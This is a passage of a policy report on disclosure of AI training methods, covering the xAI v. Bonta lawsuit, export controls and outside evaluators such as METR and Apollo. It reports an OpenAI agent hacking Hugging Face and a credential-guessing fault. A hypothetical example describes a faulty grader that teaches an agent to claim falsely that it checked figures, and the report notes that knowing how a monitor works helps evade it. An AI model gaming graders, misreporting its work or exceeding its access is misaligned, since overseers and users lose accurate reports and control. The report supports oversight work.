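xAI's first argument is that California is taking its property. The Fifth Amendment forbids the government to take private property for public use without fair compensation, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that a trade secret can count as property. xAI claims trade secrets in the sources of its datasets, their sizes, and its methods of cleaning and refining them. In its example, every developer knows to collect legal data from the courts' own websites, but one that also finds a less obvious source may train a better model. Its rivals will collect the same data once they learn of that source.

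To show that it keeps this information secret, xAI lists confidentiality agreements, access limited by role and by time, security alerts and simulated breaches. It argues that publication would destroy the secret completely, because a secret's owner has only the right to keep others out. It also complains that it began building its datasets in 2023, before legislators introduced the bill, and that the law gives it no way to mark anything as confidential.

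The second claim concerns free speech. The First Amendment protects a speaker's choice not to say something, even a plain fact, and xAI objects to being forced to talk about its data. It also argues that the law's exemptions for security, aviation and defence systems show favouritism. The third claim is that the law is too vague to follow. The law doesn't define "dataset", and xAI says it can't know whether a high-level summary "must be 100 words or 100 pages".

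In its motion, xAI describes RL as a way to refine a model, typically with a smaller, higher-quality training dataset. That description would weaken a developer's argument that the RL tasks it uses to train agents are not data and can be left out of its AB 2013 documentation.

### Why the district court refused

On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI's request to block California's AI training data law. He accepted that xAI had the right to sue because it had only partly complied with the law and the state had not ruled out enforcing it against the company, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026). But he found that xAI had not shown it was likely to win on any of its claims.

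The property claim failed because it was too general. The judge agreed that a dataset could in principle be a trade secret, but xAI had written mostly about the industry as a whole and had acknowledged that many companies' datasets overlap. PPC Land explains that xAI had not alleged that its own datasets were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes the judge's complaint about xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals".

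A company in xAI's position has to describe a secret to prove that it has one, which risks exposing it. Courts can keep such descriptions confidential, and xAI's own motion mentions orders protecting AI training data in other lawsuits. xAI could return with specifics and ask the court for the same protection.

The speech claim came closer to succeeding. Its outcome depends on which of three tests applies:

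- Under strict scrutiny, the state needs a compelling reason for the law and must tailor it narrowly. Few laws survive this.
- Under intermediate scrutiny, which courts often use for commercial speech, the law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary. This is known as the *Central Hudson* test.
- Under the more lenient *Zauderer* test, the state can require a business to disclose facts that are not controversial, provided the duty is justified and not too burdensome.

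Judge Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech, because they help people choose between AI products, and he applied intermediate scrutiny. He gave the example of a customer who, before relying on a model, wants to know whether it was trained on certain medical data. He thought it "strains credulity" to suggest that no consumer could use such information. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces much of his reasoning.

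Even so, he saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win this claim, because evidence might show that the summaries are of little use to consumers or that California could have informed them with a less demanding law. He found the vagueness claim less persuasive. The law gives a precise list after the phrase "high-level summary", and xAI had used the word "dataset" throughout its complaint without apparent difficulty.

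### The appeal

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states. It argued that even a partial account of its sources could tell rivals what to collect, as Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reports. California replied that xAI still hadn't identified a specific secret it would have to publish. Bonta called the disclosures "classic commercial speech", according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026).

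Outside groups supported the state. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit, filed a brief with 28 scholars and organisations. They compared AB 2013 to an ingredient label and asked for the lenient test. Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes a separate brief that also called for a relaxed standard and argued that people need this information as citizens as well as consumers.

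At the appeal hearing on 18 November, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The question is fair because the law's twelve topics are only a minimum. The appeals court had not published a decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI. The district court has paused its proceedings, but developers must still publish their summaries. The appeal concerns only whether xAI should get temporary relief, so a ruling would not finally settle whether the law is constitutional.

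xAI's property claim looks weak as presented. Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)* that OpenAI and Anthropic posted general summaries without suing. If the state accepts those summaries, xAI will struggle to explain why its summary would have to reveal more.

The speech claim could matter far more to other laws. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that lawyers worry a ruling based on strict scrutiny would threaten SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law. Even intermediate scrutiny would give companies stronger grounds for lawsuits that delay such laws. A spokesperson for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which signed the nonprofit's brief, called xAI's chance of winning "probably pretty low".

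### What the case implies for a law about methods

Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology defended AB 2013 partly by pointing out that it doesn't require developers to reveal source code or identify proprietary algorithms. That argument would be weaker for a law that required developers to disclose their training methods.

The property claim would get stronger as the law required more detail. A developer that only had to name RL as a stage of training would reveal only what its rivals already assume. A recipe would contain many specific secrets, and the developer could list them for the judge, which xAI did not do. A general description falls in between. For example, in the invented answer to the EU's documentation form, the remark that longer attempts had helped more than new tasks could plausibly be a trade secret.

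An ingredient label lists what is in a product without explaining how to make it, so the comparison helps here, but it is not a complete answer. Massachusetts once required tobacco companies to report the ingredients of each brand so that the state could publish them. A federal appeals court struck down that law as a taking in *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), which xAI cites.

Legislators could lower the risk of takings claims by applying the law only to future models. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court found a taking only for data the company had submitted while the law promised to keep it confidential. A developer that trains a model after a disclosure law passes can't easily claim it expected secrecy. AB 2013 reaches back to models released since January 2022, and Sokhansanj thinks this could help xAI. He also calls SB 53's allowance for trade secret redactions a "safety valve" that reduces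 exposure to such claims. If only a regulator received the methods and had to keep them confidential, they would mostly stay secret.

The best guide on free speech is a Ninth Circuit ruling, issued nine days before the xAI hearing, on two California climate laws. According to Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026), the court applied intermediate scrutiny to companies' reports of their own emissions and let that requirement stand for now. It applied strict scrutiny to reports of emissions by suppliers and customers, and to reports on how climate change might affect a company's business, and found that both requirements probably violate the First Amendment.

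Applied to agent training, the ruling suggests that the form of the question matters a great deal:

- "How did you score the model's attempts?" asks for a fact about the company's own past work, like its own emissions, and so has the best chance of intermediate scrutiny.
- "How did your suppliers make the environments they sold you?" asks about the conduct of others, and the company may have to guess.
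- "How might this training make your future models dangerous?" asks for a prediction, and on a subject where people disagree politically.

If this reading is right, a short factual description of training may be easier to defend than the risk assessments that SB 53 already requires, even though developers guard their methods much more closely than their views on risk. However, a state could argue that preventing mass casualties is a compelling reason to ask a company about the risks of its own product, and a stronger one than investors' interest in climate plans.

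A law could require companies to publish their full training recipes. These are facts about a company's own work, but every competitor could use them, while few customers could. A judge applying the intermediate test would probably ask why a description, or a confidential report to a regulator, wasn't enough.

### Why the US government can rarely forbid publication

American courts presume that a prior restraint, an order that blocks publication in advance, is unconstitutional. That presumption would apply if the US government tried to stop a university team from publishing complete instructions for training agents to break into company networks. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although the government argued that publication would damage national security.

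The closest case on publishing dangerous technical instructions is *United States v. Progressive*. In March 1979 a federal judge barred a magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which the author had pieced together largely from public sources and interviews. The government relied on a law that restricts nuclear weapons information even when private citizens work it out for themselves. It dropped the case in September after a newspaper printed similar material, and the magazine then published the article. So a judge may block publication when the danger is grave enough, but the order becomes pointless once someone else publishes the information. No American law restricts information about AI training methods the way nuclear weapons law restricts weapons information.

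The government had also tried to control encryption, the mathematics of secret codes. In the 1990s its export rules classed encryption software with weapons. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued because he needed a licence to publish an encryption program's source code online, where foreigners could read it. In May 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him, two to one. It held that programmers use source code to express ideas, and that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint because it gave officials nearly unlimited discretion, set no firm deadline and provided no proper court review.

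The victory is less solid than people often suggest. The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules in January 2000, before the rehearing. A few months later, in *Junger v. Daley*, another appeals court agreed that the First Amendment protects source code but sent the case back without deciding whether the rules were valid. Earlier, in *Karn v. Department of State*, a judge had let officials restrict the export of a disk of encryption code even though they allowed the export of a printed book containing the same code.

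These cases suggest that protection for a training recipe would vary across its parts. A paper describing the method has the strongest claim to protection, because it is ordinary scientific writing. The government would have more room to regulate training scripts and grader code, because computers can run source code as well as people read it. Model weights probably have the weakest claim, since nobody can read billions of numbers as an expression of ideas. A licensing scheme with narrow criteria, quick decisions and review by a judge would also be more likely to survive a constitutional challenge than the one Bernstein fought.

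The government can more easily keep research secret by classifying work that it owns, putting conditions on funding or enforcing signed confidentiality agreements. In the bird flu case, the American biosecurity board could only recommend that the journals leave out details. The Netherlands went further and required Ron Fouchier to get an export licence before sending his paper to *Science*. He got one under protest.

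AI companies in the United States can largely decide for themselves whether to withhold a training method. Nobody can easily stop them from publishing one, and they need a constitutional defense for withholding it only if a state tries to force them to disclose it.

### China's draft export list

China's government proposes to take a larger part in that decision. On 16 October 2026 it published draft export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026) reports that the draft would cover running a restricted model overseas, but would not cover foreigners' use of it through a website, app or programming interface. The commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse.

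The draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases. This is sensible, because governments can't use export rules to recall a paper that people have downloaded. The controls would not cover the recipe for DeepSeek-R1, for example. American export rules make a similar exception for published information. The Biden administration kept that exception in its January 2025 controls on the weights of advanced models, which the Trump administration withdrew that May.

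An American developer can generally take a method outside the export rules by publishing it. The Chinese draft offers simplified licensing for open-source exports, which suggests that a developer would still need permission before making a new release of a listed technology. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (October 2026).

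An official who reviews a release in advance could block a dangerous training method in time for that to help. But the official could also block a method because it gives Chinese companies an advantage, and the applicant might never learn which reason applied.

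## Showing training details to regulators and outside evaluators

A developer can show its training details to a few people, who then tell the public what they concluded. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants to be publicly accountable, but some of the information behind its safety work could help malicious actors, and some is "commercially sensitive, like compute or training information". It therefore lets outside evaluators read the information and publish evidence and reasoned conclusions.

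The EU's AI Office can demand documents from AI developers and fine those that refuse, but its officials may know less about training than the people they supervise. Outside evaluators often know more, but they usually see only what the developer agrees to show them. In Illinois, however, auditors will have a legal right of access starting in 2028.

### What the readers need

Regulators and outside evaluators need enough expertise to check what developers disclose. An official who reads that no grader saw a model's reasoning should know to ask for the grader settings and training logs. When Anthropic opened its offices to evaluators, Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, similarly said that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

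Outside evaluators have to be independent. Anthropic's standard is that they shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally.

An evaluator that works with several developers could lose all their secrets in one break-in. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole a key that gave them paid access to public AI models. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried and failed to reach internal data through a connection that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and increased its spending on security. Evaluators can lower the risk by reading the most dangerous material at the developer's offices and taking no copies.

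Finally, regulators and evaluators need the right to publish their findings. Suppose evaluators examine ten companies and find serious faults at four. If each company can block its own review, the public will probably read six good reviews and no bad ones. A good review is then little evidence about companies in general, and outsiders can't tell whether the other four were examined.

Evaluators need expertise, independence and secrecy, but these requirements can conflict. The people who know most about training agents have often worked at AI companies or have friends there, and strict secrecy limits whom an evaluator can ask for a second opinion.

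### METR's pilot with four companies

METR tested this arrangement in the *Frontier Risk Report* that it published in May 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The report assessed the risks from AI agents that the companies were using internally between 16 February and 16 March. METR describes the process as follows:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. It also supplied non-public information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast AI progress was moving.
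2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public information METR could disclose.
4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before publication. They could comment but had no right to approve it.

The last step improved on some earlier agreements, which had required METR to submit its reports for approval. When METR (2025) reviewed an Anthropic risk report, it asked the company to complete a checklist confirming the assumptions behind the assessment, but could not publish the answers.

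Much of the information came from a questionnaire. For example, all four companies answered that their models did not use designs that let them reason in a form humans can't read. But as Cotra complained, METR could not ask for a detailed description of how the models were trained.

For anyone interested in training, the pilot's biggest gap was the lack of a general description of the training environments and their rewards. By asking narrow questions, METR could have uncovered something like Anthropic's credential-guessing fault only if it had already thought of that possibility. A general description might have prompted an evaluator to ask how the model was rewarded for logging in to a website.

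Confidentiality also made METR's own work harder. For several months, only a very small group there could see and discuss everything the companies had shared. Cotra writes that many new considerations came up once the redactions were settled and the group could talk to more of its peers. An evaluator that has to work in private may therefore reach worse conclusions.

The companies could redact or anonymise any non-public information about themselves. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, which it admits was a subjective judgement. According to the report's redaction statement, no other redacted information "was important to our conclusions".

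This kind of statement is valuable, but it covers only the conclusions METR set out to reach. METR acknowledges that the companies removed some interesting details supporting its main claims. Readers can't assume that the public version includes everything important about how the four companies train their agents.

Any company could also leave without public notice before it approved the release of its information. The four named companies stayed, but readers cannot tell whether a fifth joined and then left.

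METR acknowledges that it accepted these terms because it depends on good working relationships with the companies. This affected both the exit option and how hard it pushed back on redactions. It sometimes dropped an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. One reader commented that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation. Avoiding comparisons would be a loss in a review of training, because it would help to know which companies check their graders for faults.

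The pilot showed that four competing companies would let the same outsiders examine their internal models and publish a report that none of them could veto. It was a much weaker test of whether they would explain their training.

### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI abilities were advancing too fast for work on preventing the risks to keep up. He proposed that every leading company give a team of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", and committed Anthropic to doing so whether or not others followed. Nolan (2026) reported the promise on 12 September in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*.

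*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a commitment under which outside evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. Amodei compared these evaluators to the supervisors that banking regulators sometimes place inside banks.

Apollo Research, a group that tests whether AI models deceive their developers, supported the idea for a practical reason. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), it pointed out that outsiders have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before release. Such tests could not have caught the incident in which an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Apollo stood to benefit from the conclusion because it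 was preparing to become an embedded evaluator itself, but its point about timing is sound.

Anthropic had started by mid-October. Six METR employees worked in its offices, on its equipment, with access to internal tools. The company was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made a similar pledge in September. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms at length, and two of the agreements cover agent training directly:

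- Apollo will place a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It will first assess whether training gave models an incentive to work against their developers. For this it will see selected checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training, as well as relevant training data and records of changes made to the training.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest RL run so far. It can examine the model's attempts at training tasks, and within the agreed limits it sets its own priorities.

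This is a big change from the pilot, when METR could not ask for a description of training. Even so, Mowshowitz thinks the agreements fall short of what Altman promised. OpenAI gives evaluators "some of the same internal resources" its researchers use, depending on what each assessment needs. An employee who noticed something odd in one training run could check others for the same problem, while an evaluator with access to only one run would have to ask OpenAI for more access.

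Evaluators also disagree about how to use the access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that developers make specific safety claims for evaluators to verify or disprove. It warns that embedding evaluators in a company may achieve little if they lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the company's decisions. Cotra prefers open-ended investigation, in which evaluators form their own hypotheses and look for evidence.

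A review that checks a developer's claims is easier to repeat and compare, but the developer can limit it by claiming less, a weakness the Illinois audits share. Open-ended review is better suited to finding unknown training faults. The OpenAI agreements include some of both kinds.

### The dispute over what evaluators may publish

Amodei promised that evaluators could publish their main findings "without editorial control", and days later OpenAI said that evaluators should have "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two people familiar with the private negotiations, who said that both companies had sought significant control over publication because they feared for their trade secrets.

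The companies also worried that evaluators working in their offices could take information to rivals. They discussed having staff watch the evaluators at work, and barring evaluators embedded at one lab from working at another at the same time. The second idea would protect secrets but make evaluators worse at their job, because someone who has seen how two companies check their graders can tell when a third is doing it badly.

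According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), on 5 October Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over what evaluators published. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods, findings and what to publish, but that it reviews and approves reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports but usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could say when it had made large cuts.

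Another source told Reuters that what labs regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge risk. One example is the scale of OpenAI's reinforcement learning, which the company left out of its account of the chain-of-thought fault. Labs and evaluators could disagree in good faith about whether to disclose a figure like that.

On 14 October METR published its proposed approach to risk assessments. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) describes how the approach worked in practice. METR could disclose any redactions and whether its findings depended on them, as in its longer assessment of Anthropic.

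METR staff had begun one review under older terms, which gave the company more power. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic removed nothing, and the reviewers made only minor changes after its comments. The table compares the terms of four recent reviews.

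| Review | What the evaluators could examine | What the company could do | What the evaluators could tell readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with four companies | Internal models and answers to questions | Redact its non-public information, or leave silently | Whether missing information was important to the conclusions |
| Jurkovic and colleagues at Anthropic | The internal risk report only | Veto the review or redact any part | That Anthropic had made no redactions |
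| METR's R&D review at Anthropic | The private risk report and extensive other data | Redact non-public information | Whether it had made cuts, and whether findings depended on them |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, checkpoints and relevant training data | Request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | How the cuts affect its conclusions |

Apollo also agreed not to publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI if Apollo misunderstands a casual remark, but it could also keep an engineer's accurate account of a training fault out of the report if OpenAI won't confirm it and Apollo doesn't have the logs to prove it.

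METR's R&D review is the best evidence so far that an evaluator can correct a company's public account. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private version of the report, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

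METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers would not have learned that from Anthropic's public report, and Anthropic's cuts to the accompanying assessment kept them from properly checking METR's reasoning. Giving evaluators the right to say that evidence is missing warns readers to be careful, but doesn't give them the evidence.

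### Whether the evaluators are independent

Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it isn't independent, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. The argument that METR isn't independent rests partly on its disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies. METR also works from a shared research centre that hosts some AI lab staff. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally have a conflict of interest.

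Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, extends the criticism to the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations that published an open letter on how embedded evaluation should work. Bak-Coleman objects that many of its members share funders linked to the AI industry, and that people move between the evaluators, the charities that support them and the AI companies. For example, the head of one member organisation, Guidelight, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

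People involved in the forum responded by pointing Bak-Coleman to AEF-1, the forum's standard for independent evaluations. Bak-Coleman (2026) objects in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that the standard's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers, and that donors may have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also cannot deal with the pressure on an evaluator that wants the company to invite it back. METR's account of its pilot shows this pressure at work, since the need for good relationships influenced which redactions METR challenged.

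Payment is another problem. Anthropic is paying Accenture to evaluate it, and acknowledged when announcing the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Goodfire's work at OpenAI will mainly be for OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz compares to contract work. But Goodfire had reportedly turned down OpenAI's offer to buy it for over $5 billion, so it seems willing to refuse OpenAI in at least some cases.

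METR does not appear to have answered Gyges directly. The closest reply is Cotra's argument, made in a personal capacity nine days later, that publishing the evidence lets other scientists judge the evaluators too. Outsiders would still have to trust that an evaluator isn't lying, but they wouldn't have to trust its judgement. METR tried to allow this kind of scrutiny in its investigation of the Hugging Face incident by publishing an appendix on its methods, though it did not publish its prompts or code.

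This answer works well when the evidence is public, but less well for training methods, which companies are especially likely to redact. Readers then have to trust the evaluator.

Gyges is clearly right that METR lacks the authority of a bank supervisor, since it can't enter Anthropic's offices without permission or order the company to stop a training run. But the charge that METR can't provide any meaningful check is too strong, because its November review publicly contradicted the emphasis of Anthropic's own report. An evaluator that independent is useful, but it can't substitute for a regulator that the company cannot dismiss.

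Anthropic's ideas for legislation include a partial remedy. The Decoder reports that developers would have to hire at least one evaluator with no financial ties to them, and that a rating and assignment system would stop them from seeking out a lenient one. An evaluator assigned by somebody else would have much less reason to please the company in order to be invited back.

### Weighing each item separately

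Access agreements specify who may see a developer's information, but not which information each reader should get. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) offer a method for deciding this in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* The paper covers models that developers use for important internal work, such as research, writing training data or maintaining the systems that train other models. It divides information about these models into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. For each category, the authors list the benefits and risks of disclosure, then look for ways to reduce the risks.

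| Information | Benefit of disclosing it | Risk | Their solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| How an internal model relates to public ones | Outsiders can infer what safety training it probably had | It could reveal a new training run long before release | Tell auditors and regulators first, and the public after a short delay |
| Which tasks the model does, such as producing training data | Outsiders can identify high-risk uses | It could reveal how the developer works | Publish a general summary and give details to trusted third parties |
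| Which safeguards the developer uses and how it tested them | Experts can find weaknesses | Attackers can find them too | Publish a general account and send details through secure channels |
| How the developer governs internal use | Outsiders can judge whether anyone is in control | Developers might avoid examining themselves closely | Publish a summary and keep detailed reviews confidential |

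Charnock and colleagues distinguish alignment practices, which shape how a model behaves, from safeguards, which catch particular violations. Publishing alignment practices generally reveals no specific vulnerability, but publishing how a monitor works could help someone get past it. This suggests that a developer can usually describe publicly what it rewards but should be more careful about describing the finished agent's monitor. The distinction helps less with training that deliberately adds a dangerous skill, which is neither an alignment practice nor a safeguard.

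They also choose four disclosures that they think offer large benefits and place little burden on companies. Three cover the behaviours a developer monitors and how it plans to respond, the safety mitigations it has in place, and how its internal models' capabilities differ from those of its public ones. The fourth, which bears directly on training, is the proportion of changes to the training pipeline that a human expert reviews, and how. A developer could answer in two sentences without revealing any of the changes. If the proportion fell from 90% to 20% in a year, outsiders would know that AI systems were altering the training of other AI systems with much less human review.

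The method's main advantage is that it replaces a general argument about openness with smaller questions. A developer with a good reason to hide a safeguard's details can't use that reason to hide whether it tested the safeguard.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders may be unable to verify a report, although they think developers have only weak incentives to mislead because a written record could later count against them. That seems optimistic when only the developer has the logs that would expose a false statement. They don't estimate how much staff and time reporting would take. For now, they also let the labs decide which information becomes public, so a company can follow their method and still put every awkward fact in the private report.

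### A hypothetical training record

The same approach works for a training record, with a decision about level of detail for each recipient. The following example is hypothetical.

Suppose a developer trains an agent with RL, using 50 million attempts across 30,000 environments. In 1,200 of these environments, the agent practises finding and exploiting security flaws, and tests show that this greatly improved its ability to attack realistic company networks. For part of the run, a faulty grader gives full marks to any office document in which the agent claims to have checked the figures, even if it didn't. The fault affects 3% of attempts, or 1.5 million.

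Here is one reasonable way to divide the record, using the three levels of naming, description and recipe.

| Item | Public | Downstream providers | Regulator | Outside evaluator | Open to dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stages of training and what the rewards favoured | Description | Description | Description | Description | No |
| Number of environments in each field | Naming of the fields | Naming of the fields | Description, with all numbers | Description, with all numbers | Yes |
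| Effect of the security training on hacking ability | Description | Description | Description | Recipe for the tests | No |
| The security environments and their graders | Naming | Naming | Recipe, at the developer's offices | Recipe, at the developer's offices | Yes |
| The grader fault and its effects | Description | Description, with advice for users | Description | Recipe | No |
| Total number of attempts | Description, as a broad range | Description, as a broad range | Exact number | Exact number | Yes |
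| The faulty grader's code and the training logs | Nothing | Nothing | Recipe, on request | Recipe | No |
| RL settings | Nothing | Nothing | Description | Recipe, if a claim depends on them | Yes |

Deciding whether to disclose is easiest for the training stages and rewards. A general description of them helps everyone understand the agent's behaviour, and competitors already know that other companies reward agents for finishing tasks.

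It is harder to decide whether a developer should publish the number of environments in each field. A developer that names security as one of the fields tells the public that it deliberately taught the agent to hack. Most readers would learn little more from a full list of numbers, but competitors would learn where the developer is investing. Someone could reasonably want the security figure published anyway, so that the public could see whether developers put more effort into this kind of training each year.

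The figure also needs context. Security accounts for 1,200 of 30,000 environments, or 4%. But if the agent made ten times as many attempts in each security environment as in each of the others, security would account for

$$\frac{1{,}200 \times 10}{1{,}200 \times 10 + 28{,}800} \approx 29\%$$

of all attempts. The regulator and the evaluator should therefore see the number of attempts in each field as well.

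The developer should tell the public how much the security training improved the agent's hacking ability, so that defenders can prepare. The evaluator needs enough detail to repeat the tests, since a developer might choose tests that make the improvement look small.

The security environments meet all the conditions for a hazardous method. They greatly increase a dangerous ability in a model, and a criminal group with an open model could use them. Reading them at the developer's offices lets the regulator and the evaluator confirm the danger without creating more copies. Some people would want officials to have more access, with their own copy to test without the developer watching. Others would give officials only a description and rely on the evaluator, as Illinois largely does with its auditors.

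The developer should disclose the grader fault publicly, because a description helps people use the agent safely and reveals little to a rival about how to build one. The description has to be careful, though. The fault affected 30% of attempts at office tasks. If those tasks made up 10% of all attempts, the developer could accurately say that the fault affected 3% of attempts overall, but that figure would mislead a company that builds an accounting assistant on the model. The company needs to know that the agent may claim to have checked figures when it hasn't, and that the company's own software should verify them.

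A reader also needs to know roughly how many attempts the training run included to judge whether the fault could have taught the agent a lasting habit. A range such as "10 million to 100 million attempts" would be enough for most purposes and of limited use to a competitor. The developer might still object that the range reveals roughly how much it spends on reinforcement learning, which it has a legitimate commercial interest in keeping private. Reasonable people could therefore disagree about publishing even the range.

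No one can check the 3% figure without the grader's code and the logs. The public doesn't need them if a competent evaluator reads them and can publish what it finds. The regulator may not need them either unless it suspects the developer's account is false.

The RL settings are the reverse of the security environments because they are valuable but not especially dangerous. A researcher who favors open science would publish them, since there is no safety reason not to. A developer that doesn't want to speed up its rivals would withhold them, even from evaluators. The table lists them as protected trade secrets, but the evaluator can see any setting that matters to a safety claim, such as one that determined how often the faulty grader ran.

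After reading the material, the evaluator might publish a statement like this:

> We examined the faulty grader's code and a random sample of the training logs. The developer's figure of 3% is accurate. In our tests, the finished agent still falsely claimed to have made checks in about one in fifty office tasks. The developer withheld its security environments for safety reasons. We have read them and agree that publishing them would help attackers. The developer also withheld its RL settings for commercial reasons, and none of our conclusions depend on them.

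## What developers have published and withheld

A few outside evaluators can now examine how Anthropic and OpenAI train their agents. Everyone else depends on what developers choose to publish, which ranges from a single sentence to complete training code.

### The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index

The broadest comparison is Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have scored major developers on 100 indicators since 2023. In the latest edition, from December 2025, they scored 13 companies on their flagship models.

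Seven companies filled in their own reports, and the team compiled reports on the other six, including Anthropic and DeepSeek, from public documents. Wan and colleagues explain that two people scored every indicator independently and agreed 89% of the time. Each company could then correct its record or disclose more, and these changes raised the average score by almost ten points. A company's score therefore partly reflects how much effort it put into the exercise.

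The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, the highest in any edition, while xAI and the image company Midjourney tied for last with 14. Meta's score fell by 29 points, OpenAI's by 14 and Anthropic's by 5.

Those falls overstate how much more secretive companies became, because the test got harder. Wan and colleagues kept only nine of the 100 indicators unchanged. In 2024, for instance, a company earned a point for any clear description of several things its model could do. In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically optimised for in post-training, and seven of the 13 companies did.

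Two changes still suggest a real decline in disclosure. AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed its training computation in 2024 but not in 2025. The share of companies that agreed to report on themselves fell from 74% to 30%.

Companies disclose least about how they build their models. This table gives the share of indicators that some of them satisfied in three areas:

| Company | How it acquired data | Properties of the data | Computation |
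|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% | 22% |
| Google | 33% | 0% | 11% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% | 44% |
| Alibaba | 17% | 20% | 11% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% | 0% |
| xAI | 0% | 0% | 11% |
| Average of all 13 | 31% | 15% | 26% |

About half the companies disclosed each stage of training and its objective, fewer than in earlier years. Only IBM released code that others could use to train its model. Anthropic earned no more than three points across all 34 indicators on building a model. It earned three for data acquisition, so it can't have earned any for its training methods.

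None of the 13 companies adequately disclosed how much its training data overlaps with the tests whose scores it reports. Outsiders therefore can't rule out that a high score from any of them partly reflects training on the test.

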